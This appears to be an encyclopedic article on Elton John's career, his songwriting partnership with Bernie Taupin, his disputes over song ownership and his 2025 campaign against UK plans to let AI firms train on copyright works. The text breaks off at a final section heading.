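# Elton John: career, songwriting with Bernie Taupin, and campaign on AI and copyright

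## Career, songwriting with Bernie Taupin, and honours, 1962 to 2024

Elton John (born Reginald Kenneth Dwight, 25 March 1947) is a British singer, composer and pianist. Since 1967 he has written most of his songs with Bernie Taupin, who writes the lyrics while John writes the music. According to the Library of Congress' *Elton John & Bernie Taupin = 2024 Gershwin Prize* (2024), John has sold more than 300 million records and given over 4,000 performances in more than 80 countries. In January 2025 he joined the public opposition to UK government plans on AI training, the process of adjusting an AI model using large numbers of existing works such as texts, songs or images. By May he was one of the plans' best-known opponents.

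The argument was about copyright, and John had by then lived off copyright for more than fifty years.

### Bluesology, Liberty Records and "Your Song"

Dwight grew up in Pinner, a London suburb. He played the piano from age three and won a childhood scholarship to the Royal Academy of Music. The Rock & Roll Hall of Fame's *Elton John* (1994) reports that he preferred Buddy Holly, Chuck Berry and Jerry Lee Lewis to Chopin and Mozart. In 1962 he and some friends formed a band, Bluesology, which by the mid-1960s was accompanying American soul acts on tour. From 1966 it backed the singer Long John Baldry. Dwight later took the name "Elton" from Bluesology's saxophonist, Elton Dean, and "John" from Baldry.

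In 1967 Liberty Records advertised for songwriters in the *New Musical Express*. Dwight, who could compose music but not write lyrics, answered the advertisement. Taupin, a 17-year-old from rural Lincolnshire, sent in a bundle of lyrics, according to the Songwriters Hall of Fame's *Bernie Taupin*. Liberty took on neither of them, but its talent scout, Ray Williams, gave Dwight an unopened envelope of Taupin's lyrics from the pile of submissions. Dwight set them to music and sent the music to Taupin.

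The publisher Dick James hired John and Taupin as staff songwriters in 1968, and for about two years they wrote mostly for other singers. One of their songs, "I Can't Go On (Living Without You)", competed to be Lulu's entry for the 1969 Eurovision Song Contest and came last of six. John's first album, *Empty Sky*, appeared in 1969, and his second, *Elton John*, in April 1970. "Your Song", from the second album, became his first hit as a singer, reaching number eight in the United States and number seven in the UK by early 1971.

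### How John and Taupin write

Taupin writes a complete lyric alone and gives or sends it to John, who only then starts looking for a melody at the piano. By 1970, John could set a lyric to music within an hour, according to the Songwriters Hall of Fame's *Elton John and Bernie Taupin*. If the music takes too long to come, he drops the lyric and tries another.

Most songwriting teams start with the melody, according to the Rock & Roll Hall of Fame essay, but Taupin writes the words before John writes the music. Taupin therefore doesn't have to match the line lengths and repeats of an existing tune, and John has to find music for lines of uneven length that do not fall neatly into verse and chorus. The essay gives "Your Song" as an example.

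At first John and Taupin lived in John's mother's flat, where Taupin wrote on the edge of a bunk bed and John worked at a piano in another room. For years they hardly discussed a song once Taupin had delivered the words. More recently Taupin has often joined John in the studio while John composes, but Taupin still writes the lyrics first.

The 2017 film *The American Epic Sessions* shows this process. Its makers had reassembled a 1920s recording system, which cuts a performance straight to disc, and invited musicians to use it. John arrived with a new lyric, "Two Fingers of Whiskey". According to Third Man Records' *Watch Elton John and Jack White Team Up for a Spirited Performance* (2022), he composed the song on camera from words Taupin had just given him. He then recorded it with the guitarist Jack White in one take, through a single microphone. The film is good evidence that John writes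 the music after the words and does so quickly, but it shows only a lyric that worked, not how many he abandons.

### Words, music and recording

"Your Song" also shows that one song can involve several separate rights. Taupin wrote the words at a kitchen table in 1969, John wrote the music that October, and in January 1970 John recorded it at Trident Studios in London with session musicians and the producer Gus Dudgeon. UK law protects the words and the music as separate works, each with its own author. The music business usually deals with them together as the composition copyright, which a music publisher normally manages. The recording copyright is separate. It covers one recorded performance of the song, and a record company or the artist usually holds it. Anyone who records the song again creates a new recording copyright but doesn't change the composition copyright. The American band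 Three Dog Night released "Your Song" on an album in March 1970, a month before John did, and in 2010 the English singer Ellie Goulding took it to number two in the UK. Goulding's version earns money for John and Taupin as the writers, for Goulding as the performer, and for her record company as the owner of the recording. The owner of John's 1970 recording gets nothing from it. A film-maker who wants John's own performance on a soundtrack needs one licence for the composition and another for the recording. A licence is a rights holder's permission to use a work, normally for payment and on stated terms. Different organisations can also collect the two writers' shares. In the United States, John's catalogue is with BMI, according to the Songwriters Hall of Fame's *Elton John*, and Taupin's is with ASCAP, according to its entry on him. BMI and ASCAP are rival organisations that license public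 performances of songs and pay the writers and publishers.

### Seven number-one albums

The quick method suited John's pace in the 1970s. The Songwriters Hall of Fame counts 14 John and Taupin albums with Dudgeon as producer between 1970 and 1976. Mojo's *Elton John His Best Albums Ranked* gives a stricter count of nine studio albums in six years, and lists seven consecutive US number ones. That run began with *Honky Château* in 1972, ended with *Rock of the Westies* in 1975, and included *Goodbye Yellow Brick Road*, the 1973 double album with "Candle in the Wind" and "Bennie and the Jets".

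John's run of seven US number-one albums includes a greatest-hits compilation, and it is consecutive only if *Empty Sky*, his first album, is excluded. That album came out late in the United States, in the middle of the run, and peaked at number six, according to Billboard Stats' *Elton John*, an unofficial tally of chart data.

In 1975, *Captain Fantastic and the Brown Dirt Cowboy* entered the US chart at number one on 7 June, and *Rock of the Westies* did the same on 8 November. They were the first two albums to do so, according to Guinness World Records' *First two albums to debut at No.1 on US albums chart*. *Captain Fantastic* is about John and Taupin's partnership. Taupin's lyrics go back to their years as struggling songwriters in London, and one of the songs, "We All Fall in Love Sometimes", describes their friendship.

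### The break, other lyricists and the return

After *Blue Moves* in October 1976, the two stopped writing albums together. John announced in November 1977 that he was retiring from performing, but he did not stay retired for long. Taupin worked with other musicians, including the American singer Alice Cooper. John later said of the separation, without mentioning a quarrel, "We were all weary, feeling the pressure, and needed a break." The Rock & Roll Hall of Fame essay puts the gap at two years. It was never complete, since John released "Ego", a single with Taupin's words, in 1978 and put other songs of theirs on B-sides.

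John had hits without Taupin in this period, though fewer of them. His main lyricist was Gary Osborne. Their first album, *A Single Man* (1978), produced two top-20 singles in the UK and none in the United States. Critics panned the disco album *Victim of Love* (1979). "Little Jeannie", with lyrics by Osborne, reached number three in the US in 1980.

Taupin came back gradually. He wrote some of the lyrics for *21 at 33* (1980), and he wrote "Empty Garden", about the murder of John Lennon, for *Jump Up!* (1982). *Too Low for Zero* (1983) was the first album since the break with lyrics entirely by Taupin. Two of its singles, "I'm Still Standing" and "I Guess That's Why They Call It the Blues", reached the UK top five. From then on Taupin was again the main lyricist on John's solo albums.

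Album sales stayed below their old level. Of the albums John released in the second half of the 1980s, only *Reg Strikes Back* (1988) made the US top 20. His singles did better, and in 1990 "Sacrifice" became his first solo number one in the UK. "Don't Go Breaking My Heart", a duet with Kiki Dee, had reached number one in 1976, according to Official Charts' *Elton John sets new Official UK Chart record*, so the Rock & Roll Hall of Fame essay is wrong to call "Sacrifice" his first British number one.

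### Film, theatre and "Candle in the Wind 1997"

John often works with lyricists other than Taupin when he writes for film and the stage. Tim Rice wrote the lyrics for John's songs in Disney's 1994 film *The Lion King*. Three of the five songs nominated for that year's Academy Award for Best Original Song came from the film, and "Can You Feel the Love Tonight" won. John and Rice then wrote the musical *Aida*. The playwright Lee Hall wrote the words for *Billy Elliot the Musical*, which opened in London in 2005 and ran there for 4,566 performances. John's one stage musical with Taupin, *Lestat*, closed on Broadway in 2006 after 39 performances.

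John wrote only the music for all of these. He nearly always sets another person's words, so most of his songs have a second author with their own rights.

That division is clear in John's best-selling record. Taupin wrote "Candle in the Wind" in 1973 about Marilyn Monroe. When Diana, Princess of Wales, died on 31 August 1997, Taupin wrote new words to the old tune at John's request. John sang "Candle in the Wind 1997" at the funeral in Westminster Abbey on 6 September and has never performed it live again. The Library of Congress gives worldwide sales of more than 33 million. It is the UK's best-selling single, with 4.94 million copies sold there, according to Official Charts. About £55 million went to charities that Diana had supported.

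### The farewell tour and later records

John began his last tour, Farewell Yellow Brick Road, in Allentown, Pennsylvania, in September 2018. He said he wanted to spend more time with his family. The pandemic and his health interrupted the tour, which ended in Stockholm on 8 July 2023 after more than 300 shows. It was the highest-earning tour ever at the time, though Taylor Swift's Eras Tour has since overtaken it. Two weeks before the final concert, John closed the Glastonbury Festival, and the British television audience peaked at 7.6 million.

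During the long pause, John had a hit with "Cold Heart". The Australian group Pnau made the track in 2021 by combining four of his older songs, with Dua Lipa as the other singer. The songs were "Sacrifice", "Rocket Man", "Kiss the Bride" and "Where's the Shoorah?", according to Rolling Stone UK's *Elton John becomes first artist with UK top 10 single*. "Cold Heart" reached number one in the UK that October and made John the first artist with a UK top-ten single in six different decades.

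Some of John's later chart success came from old songs. His only top-ten single of the 2010s, according to the Official Charts list, was "Step into Christmas", first released in 1973. *Diamonds*, a hits collection from 2017, reached number one in the UK in January 2025, in its 374th week on the chart. The rights to songs from the 1970s were still worth a good deal of money when John began to campaign about those rights.

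*Who Believes in Angels?*, John's album with the American singer-songwriter Brandi Carlile, came out in April 2025 and became his tenth UK number-one album, according to Official Charts' *Elton John and Brandi Carlile land first collaborative Number 1 album*. John, Carlile, Taupin and the producer Andrew Watt had started in the studio in 2023 with nothing prepared, planning to finish in 20 days. John told Michigan Public (2025) that he wanted "to be unprepared and have a big adventure". The first few sessions went badly. *The American Epic Sessions* had filmed John writing one song eight years before the album came out, although Michigan Public's report describes the album as the first time he had let a film crew record him writing.

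### Honours

Many of John's awards are for singing, performing or charity. Fewer relate to his songwriting, and he shares several of those with Taupin.

John and Taupin entered the Songwriters Hall of Fame together on 27 May 1992, at its *1992 Induction and Awards Gala* in New York. In 2013 the hall gave them its highest honour, the Johnny Mercer Award, which is open only to earlier inductees. John won 13 Ivor Novello Awards between 1973 and 2001, according to Universal Music Publishing Group's *Elton John*. The Ivors Academy, the UK membership body for songwriters and composers, gives these awards.

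The Rock and Roll Hall of Fame inducted John as a performer in 1994, according to the Hall's *Elton John*. It did not induct Taupin until 2023, when John gave the induction speech.

John was knighted in 1998 for services to music and charity. In 2020 he became a member of the Order of the Companions of Honour, a small British order for people with a long record of national achievement. Neither honour is specifically for songwriting, but because of them he entered the copyright dispute as an establishment figure as well as a pop star.

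In January 2024 John completed an EGOT, the set of four major US entertainment awards (Emmy, Grammy, Oscar and Tony). He was the 19th person to do so, according to Official Charts' *Elton John becomes third musician to achieve rare EGOT status*. The Emmy was for the broadcast of his farewell concert at Dodger Stadium in Los Angeles, and the Tony was for the score of *Aida*. He won his first Oscar with Rice for a song from *The Lion King*, and his second with Taupin for "(I'm Gonna) Love Me Again", from the 2019 film *Rocketman*.

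John has won five Grammys from 37 nominations, according to the Recording Academy's *Elton John*. The academy gives the awards, so its count is the most reliable. Universal Music Publishing Group counts six because it includes a Grammy Legend award, which is an honorary prize. Taupin has had three nominations and no wins, according to the Recording Academy's *Bernie Taupin*. The hit "Candle in the Wind 1997" did win a Grammy, but it was for best male pop vocal performance, so it went to John as the singer.

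Lists of John's UK number-one singles also differ, with some giving nine and others ten. Official Charts, which compiles the chart, has ten. The ninth was "Merry Christmas", a duet with Ed Sheeran from December 2021, according to Official Charts' *Merry Christmas*. The tenth, within weeks, was "Sausage Rolls for Everyone", a comedy version of the same song with the internet duo LadBaby. The lists of nine probably omit it.

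The last major honour of the period was the 2024 Gershwin Prize for Popular Song, which the Library of Congress, the US national library, gave jointly to John and Taupin. The Librarian of Congress chooses the winner after consulting a board of scholars, performers, songwriters and others. The library scheduled the tribute concert for 20 March in Washington, according to the Associated Press' *Elton John and Bernie Taupin to receive the 2024 Gershwin Prize* (2024). Earlier winners include Paul Simon, Carole King, and Burt Bacharach and Hal David, who also worked together as composer and lyricist.

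## Song ownership and public campaigning before the AI dispute

John and Taupin did not own the composition copyright in "Your Song", "Rocket Man" or "Candle in the Wind" when the Library of Congress gave them the Gershwin Prize in 2024. They had signed the songs over to a publisher before writing them, and they sued unsuccessfully in the 1980s to get them back.

### The contract with Dick James

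James was a former dance-band singer who made millions from publishing the Beatles and later John, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Dick James, Publisher of Early Beatles Music, Dies in London*. According to most accounts, John and Taupin became his staff songwriters in 1968, but their publishing agreement dates from 1967. John was then 20 and Taupin 17, both under the age of majority in England, which was 21. Wynn Davies, in *Why Frankie, Elton and Gilbert went to court*, reports that John's mother signed without negotiation because the family trusted James.

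Very few of the songs they wrote for other singers made it onto a record, according to the Songwriters Hall of Fame. But the agreement covered everything the two wrote for six years, including the songs John later made famous himself. It gave Dick James Music the copyrights permanently and had no provision for a higher royalty rate if the songs succeeded, according to Stars and Stripes' *Elton John and songwriting partner win royalties suit but lose copyrights* (1985). John also signed a recording deal with James, so James's companies held the master tapes too.

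Terms like these were common. Amarasingham's doctoral thesis on music contracts, *Principles, policies and practices in the determination of fair terms*, describes the standard contract that the songwriter Tony Macaulay signed with another publisher, Schroeder, in 1966. It ran for five years and renewed automatically for five more if his royalties passed £5,000. Macaulay received a £50 advance and half the net royalties. Schroeder owned every song he wrote in the period, could sell the copyrights to anyone, and had no duty to publish any of the songs. It could also leave the contract at a month's notice, which Macaulay could not do. In 1974 the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, held that the contract was an unreasonable restraint of trade.

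Macaulay's victory came too late to help John and Taupin much. Their six years with James were already over, and they wanted their old songs back rather than the freedom to write for someone else.

### *John v James*

John and Taupin therefore relied mainly on undue influence, a doctrine that lets a court cancel a contract if one side took advantage of the other's trust. As Amarasingham explains, the weaker side does not have to prove any threat or pressure. If one side depended heavily on the other, the court presumes undue influence, and the stronger side must show that the weaker one agreed freely and with full information. A lack of independent legal advice counts heavily against the stronger side, and honest intentions are no defence. The singer Gilbert O'Sullivan had recently won a case against his manager, Gordon Mills, on this ground.

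The trial lasted 50 days in 1985. John and Taupin asked for the copyrights and master tapes of their early work, which amounted to 136 songs according to Wynn Davies and more than 140 according to Stars and Stripes. Other publishers had reason to follow the case because many of them held songs on similar terms. In early November, *Publishers await outcome of DJM/John case* (1985), in the trade paper Music Week, reported that the judge, Mr Justice Nicholls, had begun the "mammoth task" of reviewing the evidence.

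Nicholls gave judgment on 29 November. He called the 1967 deal "an unreasonably hard bargain", but added that James had not consciously sought an unfair advantage and had contributed significantly to the pair's success by giving them a start. He did not return the songs to them. Wynn Davies attributes this broadly to lapse of time. A court may refuse to cancel a contract for undue influence if the claimant has waited too long. John and Taupin had gone to court in 1982, some fifteen years after signing, whereas O'Sullivan had sued nine years after his first contracts with Mills.

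A musician can win a claim to a song after a long delay. *A BPC Litigation Playlist*, by the High Court judges Zacaroli and Foxton (2024), describes the case of Matthew Fisher, who played the organ solo on Procol Harum's "A Whiter Shade of Pale" in 1967 but did not claim a share of the song until 2004. The House of Lords upheld his claim in 2009. Fisher was asking the court to confirm that he already owned a share, whereas John and Taupin had transferred their copyrights and needed the court to undo the transfer, which is much harder to get after a long delay.

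They did better on royalties. The agreement gave them half of what James's company received from publishers abroad. James had set up his own foreign companies to do that publishing, and they took a cut before sending the rest to London. Suppose a song earns £100 in France. If an independent French publisher keeps £20 and sends £80 to London, the writers share £40. If James's own French company keeps £50 and sends £50, the writers share £25, and James's group keeps the other £75.

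In *John v James*, Nicholls held that James's company had a fiduciary duty to John and Taupin, a duty of loyalty that goes beyond the wording of a contract, even though it owned the copyrights outright. The writers were entitled to expect it to bargain with foreign publishers at arm's length, with no conflict between its interests and theirs. James's side had argued that the company only had to act honestly and avoid arrangements that no reasonable publisher would make. Nicholls replied, "That cannot be right," because the company could then publish abroad through its own subsidiary and set the subsidiary's fee itself, and the writers could not object as long as the terms were common in the trade.

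Nicholls did not set a figure. Stars and Stripes reported that the songwriters' lawyer expected up to £5 million including interest, while Stephen James, managing director of the publishing firm, said it would be no more than £500,000. The two sides settled confidentially, though Wynn Davies says people believed the sum was several million pounds. The case cost an estimated £1.5 million, and John paid Dick James's personal legal costs. Dick James died in February 1986, about two months after the judgment.

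Zacaroli and Foxton call the suit unsuccessful, which is fair regarding the copyrights but leaves out the royalties. Taupin said at the time that they had not kept their copyright but had won the moral argument.

### What the later songs were worth

John and Taupin kept the rights to the songs they wrote after the James agreement. In November 1992 they licensed them to the publisher Warner/Chappell for an estimated $39 million. *John, Taupin to Ink $39-Million Publishing Pact* (Los Angeles Times, 1992) called this the largest cash advance in the history of music publishing. Prince had set the previous record, about $19 million, two months earlier.

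The $39 million was an advance on royalties, and John and Taupin kept ownership of the songs. For 12 years Warner/Chappell would collect the royalties on the post-1974 songs and on those from John's next four studio albums. It would keep an estimated 15 to 20 per cent and hold back the writers' 80 to 85 per cent until it had recovered the advance. At those rates, the songs had to earn between $46 million and $49 million before John and Taupin received any more money. Warner/Chappell evidently thought the songs would earn that much, although the deal did not include "Candle in the Wind" or anything else from the James years. For comparison, the newspaper reported that Michael Jackson paid $48 million in 1985 to own the Beatles' catalogue outright.

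PolyGram bought the early songs in 1990 from the late Dick James's company, and Universal later bought PolyGram. In 2005 John and Taupin each signed a separate agreement for Universal's publishing arm to manage the later songs too. Walsh (2005) noted in *UMPG Signs Elton John* that the deals would bring the whole catalogue under one publisher for the first time in decades, although Universal owned the copyrights up to 1974 and each writer controlled his own interest in the songs after that.

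John had long experience of contracts going wrong, but he was not a good businessman and had usually left the details to other people. He sued the accountants Price Waterhouse, arguing that they should have made sure his former manager, John Reid, paid certain touring costs out of Reid's own commission. He lost in 2001 after a four-month trial, and lost again on appeal. Zacaroli and Foxton recount that Reid's share had reached 20 per cent of gross revenue, and that John told the court that if he were a banker "the bank would be broke in about five days".

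### A bootleg and a remix

On 17 November 1970, John and his band played live on the New York radio station WABC-FM. Dick James Music chose 40 minutes of the performance for an album, called *17-11-70* in Britain and *11-17-70* in the United States. Several weeks before its release, a bootlegger on the American east coast began selling all 60 minutes, and paid nothing to the people who had made the music. The bootleg hurt the album's US sales, but nobody can say by how much because bootleggers publish no figures. US federal copyright did not cover sound recordings until February 1972, so in 1971 it protected the songs on the bootleg but not the performance.

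"Cold Heart", the 2021 hit that Pnau built from four of John's old songs, involved at least as much borrowing. John had encouraged the group for years and let them use his original recordings for an earlier album, *Good Morning to the Night*, which reached number one in the UK in 2012. He was credited as a performer on "Cold Heart", and he and Taupin shared the writing credit with Pnau. The track combined "Rocket Man", from the years when James owned everything they wrote, with three later songs whose rights they had kept. John had given up ownership of one of the four songs but still earned from all of them, because each was licensed for the new record in return for a royalty.

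He clearly had no objection to younger musicians taking his recordings apart with a computer. Pnau had asked, and the bootlegger had not.

### Lobbying and public positions

John's longest campaign has been about HIV. He founded the Elton John AIDS Foundation in 1992, and it has since raised more than £300 million. Through this work he learned how to deal with legislators. He gave evidence to US Senate committees in 2002 and 2015, asking them to keep funding HIV treatment abroad.

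In November 2023, the all-party parliamentary group on HIV and AIDS held a reception at Westminster in John's honour, where he spoke. He wanted more hospital emergency departments to test patients' blood for HIV routinely unless they refused, as part of a plan to end new infections in England by 2030. The government announced the same week that it would extend the testing to 46 more departments. HIV charities had been asking for this for years, so John cannot take all the credit, but he had a specific request, a deadline and cross-party support.

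His complaint about touring visas was angrier but achieved less. The Brexit trade deal ended British musicians' right to work freely across the European Union and left them with separate rules on visas and work permits in each country. In January 2021 John and more than 100 other musicians signed an open letter accusing the government of failing them. He later argued that stars like him could pay someone to fill in the forms, but that new acts could not and would lose the chance to learn their trade in front of foreign audiences. In August 2021 ministers said that 19 EU countries allowed some short tours without a visa, but they did not get the EU-wide waiver the musicians wanted.

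John left Twitter in December 2022 as a personal protest and did not call for a new law. Elon Musk had bought the company in October, and in November it stopped enforcing its rules against false claims about Covid-19. John said the change would "allow misinformation to flourish unchecked". Musk replied that he loved John's music and asked which misinformation he had in mind. John was by now willing to criticise a technology company in public, but over what it let people post rather than copyright. Neither he nor Taupin appears to have said anything publicly about AI before January 2025.

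John supported Labour before he came into conflict with its government. In the last week of the 2024 general election campaign, he headlined a celebrity rally for the party. "Let's get behind Labour to win on July 4!" he said, a line that the Spectator's *Elton John: Labour are 'absolute losers'* (2025) quoted the following May. The piece is a gossip column written with amusement at his change of mind, but the quotation is a clear endorsement. Labour won, and within a year John said he felt betrayed.

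## The UK dispute over AI training and John's part in it, December 2024 to June 2025

The plan that turned John against the Labour government, a copyright exception for AI training, appeared on 17 December 2024, less than six months after he had headlined the party's election rally. Ministers published it as a consultation, asking for views before settling the policy. The Data Bill, which was already before the House of Lords, was separate legislation about how businesses and public bodies use data. It never contained the exception, but press reports often merged the two. Fortune (2025), for instance, reported that the government wanted to introduce the exception with the Bill. Opponents of the plan used the Bill to fight it because Parliament was voting on the Bill, not the consultation.

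### The opt-out model

The UK government's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2024) set out four options: leave the law as it was, require a licence for all AI training on copyright works, allow such training without permission, or allow it unless the rights holder had objected. Ministers preferred the last, the opt-out model.

The opt-out model depended on a new text and data mining exception, a rule that allows copying for computer analysis without the rights holder's permission. Under existing law, a firm that copies a song in the UK to train a model needs a licence unless an exception applies. The UK already had a text and data mining exception for non-commercial research. The new one would have covered commercial AI training on any work that a firm could lawfully access, including works on the open internet. A songwriter or other rights holder who wanted to refuse, or to charge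 for a licence, would first have had to reserve the rights in a form that software could read.

Ministers wrote that they would not introduce the exception without strong rules on disclosure by AI firms and an easy way for rights holders to opt out. No easy way to opt out existed yet. The most widely used tool was robots.txt, a file that lists the parts of a website that visiting programs should leave alone. It can block a site but can't mark an individual song wherever it appears. If a songwriter blocks AI programs from her own website and a radio station puts the same track on its site without a block, her file doesn't protect the station's copy. The government suggested that an opt-out might also need to cover other copies of the same work, so that developers would have to try to avoid them all, but it had not settled the point and asked for views.

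Universal owned the songs John and Taupin wrote up to 1974, so Universal rather than John would have decided whether to opt "Your Song" out of AI training.

### The January amendments

Baroness Beeban Kidron, a film-maker who sits in the Lords without a party, wanted to make the existing law enforceable. The text of her first amendments is in UK Parliament's *Second Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved on Report* (2025). They would have required ministers to make regulations for AI firms with links to the UK, wherever those firms did their training. The firms would have had to:

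- comply with UK copyright law, even for copying done abroad
- name their crawlers, the programs that collect material from websites, and state who ran each one and why
- disclose the web addresses they had collected from, with enough detail to identify individual works, and update the list monthly.

A website could not have lost its place in search results for blocking AI crawlers. The Information Commissioner, the UK's data regulator, would have enforced the disclosure rules, and copyright owners could have sued firms that broke them.

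John entered the dispute on 26 January 2025 with a statement in the Sunday Times backing Paul McCartney, who had just told the BBC that it was the government's job to protect artists. John argued that the plan would let large technology companies train on musicians' work for nothing and then produce music that competed with it, which would cut young artists' earnings further.

The Lords debated the amendments two days later. Kidron thanked "Paul McCartney, Elton and David" among some 40,000 supporters, according to the transcript in Parallel Parliament's *Report (2nd Day)* (2025). David was presumably David Furnish, John's husband and manager. Peers then defeated the government by 145 votes to 126. UK Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]* (2025) records this as a vote on amendment 44A. That amendment only required the Commissioner to report on its enforcement work, but the vote decided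 the whole package, according to Alliance News' *UK government defeat in Lords over protecting copyright from AI* (2025).

### The open letter and the votes of May

By May, MPs had removed Kidron's clauses from the Bill, and the government had added commitments to publish an economic impact assessment and a report on AI firms' use of copyright works. On 7 May the Commons also changed the Bill's official title to mention copyright and AI. Chris Bryant, the data minister, proposed the change, according to TheyWorkForYou's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [Lords]* (2025). A week later Bryant told MPs that the Bill "does not deal with copyright or artificial intelligence", even though he had proposed adding both to its title. He was right that it did not change the copyright rules.

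On 10 May more than 400 artists and others, including John, McCartney, Dua Lipa, Kate Bush and the actor Ian McKellen, published an open letter to the prime minister, Keir Starmer. They warned against giving their work away to "a handful of powerful overseas tech companies", according to Bloomberg Law's *Elton John, Dua Lipa Urge UK to Rethink AI Copyright Plans* (2025). They also wrote that they were "not against progress or innovation", as quoted in Zemler's *Elton John calls UK government 'absolute losers' over AI copyright plans*. John posted that the letter asked Starmer to support proposals to protect copyright, the next of which was two days away.

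This was Kidron's amendment 49B, a shorter version of her January package. It would have given ministers 12 months to draft regulations requiring AI firms to publish information about the material they used, including a way for copyright owners to find all their works in it. Firms would still have had to identify their crawlers, and ministers could have set lighter rules for small companies. The amendment dropped the requirement that firms obey UK copyright law when training abroad.

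Several reports made 49B sound stronger than it was. The Independent's *Sir Elton John 'incredibly betrayed' by Government's path on copyright law* (2025) said it would ensure that copyright holders would have to give permission. The text in UK Parliament's *Commons Insistence and Disagreement with Lords Amendments with Reasons* would have required disclosure but contains no rule on permission. Whether a firm needed a licence would still have depended on existing law. Disclosure still matters for enforcing that law, because a songwriter who doesn't know that a firm has copied a song can't demand payment or sue.

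Peers passed 49B on 12 May by 272 votes to 125, and the Commons rejected it on 14 May by 297 to 168. The only reason MPs formally gave was that it would cost public money, a standard reason the Commons can give without adding another.

### The BBC interview

On 18 May, John called the government "absolute losers" on *Sunday with Laura Kuenssberg*, the BBC's main political interview programme. He called Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, "a bit of a moron" and said Starmer needed to "wise up". He said ministers would be "committing theft, thievery on a high scale" if they let AI firms use artists' work without paying. He was ready to take ministers to court, according to the BBC's *Elton John brands government 'absolute losers' over AI copyright plans*. It is unclear on what grounds he could sue, since UK courts cannot strike down an Act of Parliament.

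John also said that the Lords had voted "more than two to one in our favour". This was correct, as the ratio was about 2.2 to one in UK Parliament's official count of the 12 May vote. However, peers had voted for disclosure and had not voted on the opt-out model.

By then Kyle had reportedly stopped favouring the opt-out model. In the Commons on 14 May, the Labour MP Anneliese Midgley read out an Observer report in which a source close to him said it was "no longer his preferred option". She and another Labour MP asked Bryant to confirm this. Bryant said only that the government was "open-minded" and was working through 11,500 responses, according to Parallel Parliament's *Consideration of Lords message* (2025). John was therefore attacking a plan that Kyle may already have dropped in private, but the government had not publicly committed to dropping it. It abandoned its preference for an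 opt-out only in March 2026, according to the House of Commons' *AI and copyright* (2026).

### "Theft" and the law

John was speaking rhetorically when he used the words "theft" and "criminal". In English law, theft means dishonestly taking property with the intention of permanently depriving its owner of it, and a songwriter still has the song after an AI firm has copied it. The usual remedy for unauthorised copying is a civil claim for infringement. If Parliament had created the exception, copying within its terms would not have been infringement. John's complaint is stronger as a moral one, that the government was about to give away something that belonged to other people.

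Whether AI firms were already breaking the law was a harder question. Ministers called the law "disputed". Kidron told the Lords that judges, lawyers and academics all agreed it was clear, and that the many court cases did not make it less so. She had a good point about the basic rule, since the government's own paper states plainly that copying a work for AI training needs a licence unless an exception applies.

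The dispute was over how to apply that rule. According to the UK government, some developers argued that existing exceptions covered their training in the UK. They could also argue that UK law did not apply to training done elsewhere, because copyright law applies in the country where the copying happens. Rights holders rejected both arguments. The picture agency Getty Images was suing the AI company Stability AI in the High Court, but ministers expected the courts to take several years to settle the question and did not want to wait.

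### Young artists, payment and the human source of music

John could afford to go to court, as his case against Dick James had shown, but his main argument in May was about people who could not. He told the BBC that young artists "haven't got the resources to keep checking or fight big tech", as quoted in Holton's *'Criminal': Elton John condemns UK's AI copyright plans*.

This was his best argument, and ministers largely accepted it. In the consultation paper they acknowledged that rights holders often had to deal with several opt-out systems, that some were hard to use, and that AI firms had no obligation to provide any. Bryant told MPs that Getty could defend its rights because it had "deep pockets", but that an individual artist was in a quite different position. He hoped for a technical solution that would let everyone opt out cheaply across all AI services, but said that "it does not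 exist at the moment".

John was less exact about consent and payment. He spoke as if the plan would let AI firms take everything for nothing. Under the opt-out model, rights holders could still have refused or charged for a licence, and ministers argued that this would lead to more licensing. That might have been true for large publishers and record companies, which have staff to manage their rights. The right to refuse would have been little use to a new songwriter without a workable way to exercise it, so John's simplification was more accurate for the people he was talking about than for himself.

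John also argued that a machine "doesn't have a soul, doesn't have a heart", whereas people make things to bring pleasure to others. Many listeners would agree, but this has little to do with who should pay for training. If the machine's music were excellent, songwriters would have just as strong a claim to payment, and arguably a more urgent one, because the music would compete with their own.

John said in the BBC interview that he did not oppose AI as such, but that there should be a line when it came to music and creativity, according to Channels TV's *Elton John Blasts UK Government Over 'Criminal' Copyright Plans* (2025).

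### The replies from ministers and AI developers

The government responded to John that "no changes" to copyright law would go ahead unless it was "completely satisfied they work for creators". Ministers also argued that the Kidron amendments pre-empted the consultation and dealt piecemeal with a subject that needed a complete solution.

The charge of pre-empting the consultation was fair against the January amendments, which would have made firms obey UK copyright law wherever they trained. That requirement was part of the consultation paper's second option, requiring a licence in all cases, which ministers had already argued against. The charge was much weaker against amendment 49B, because ministers had called transparency a "prerequisite" of their own plan, and firms could have disclosed what they used under any of the options.

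Bryant had better objections to the detail. He pointed out that 49B would do nothing for artists for months and left the Secretary of State to devise the enforcement, which he thought needed its own Bill. He also thought it would be hard to write disclosure rules that suited both large and small companies. He proposed two working groups instead, one on transparency and one on technical standards, but would not give a date for legislation. Simon Hoare, a Conservative MP, told him this was "rather cold comfort".

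Both sides used some figures that were weak evidence for their case. The technology department answered John by saying that the Data Bill would add £10 billion to the economy over ten years, but the Bill did not contain the opt-out model. Kidron had compared a possible £47 billion a year from AI with the £126 billion a year that the creative industries contribute, but nobody was forecasting that AI training would eliminate that entire contribution.

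AI developers left much of the public argument to ministers. The large technology platforms refused to appear before a joint sitting of two Commons committees, according to Chi Onwurah, who chaired one of them. According to the government, developers considered training in the UK risky because the law was unclear, so the leading ones trained in countries with clearer or looser rules. This left UK songwriters with no rights under UK law over that training and put small British AI firms that could not move abroad at a disadvantage. A strict licensing rule might therefore drive away investment without producing many more licences, and some of the best models might not be available in the UK.

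This is the most serious objection to what John wanted. A right to refuse is of limited use if a firm can avoid it by copying the song in another country. To prevent this, Kidron proposed in January that UK law apply to any firm with links to the UK. That might have worked, but only if firms valued British customers enough to comply.

The opt-out model also had support from outside the industry. In *Response Submitted to Consultation on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*, written for the Open Future Foundation, a policy group, Keller (2025) called the European Union's similar rule "a sensible balance". The government was less sure about the EU rule, admitting that it was not always clear what counted as a valid opt-out there and that it did not know whether the rule had led to more licensing. In *Response to the Intellectual Property Office consultation on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*,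 Lees and Pavis (2025) thought the model unlikely to meet the government's aims in its current form. They wrote for a network that included AI developers, academics and people from the creative industries.

### The last votes and the Billboard award

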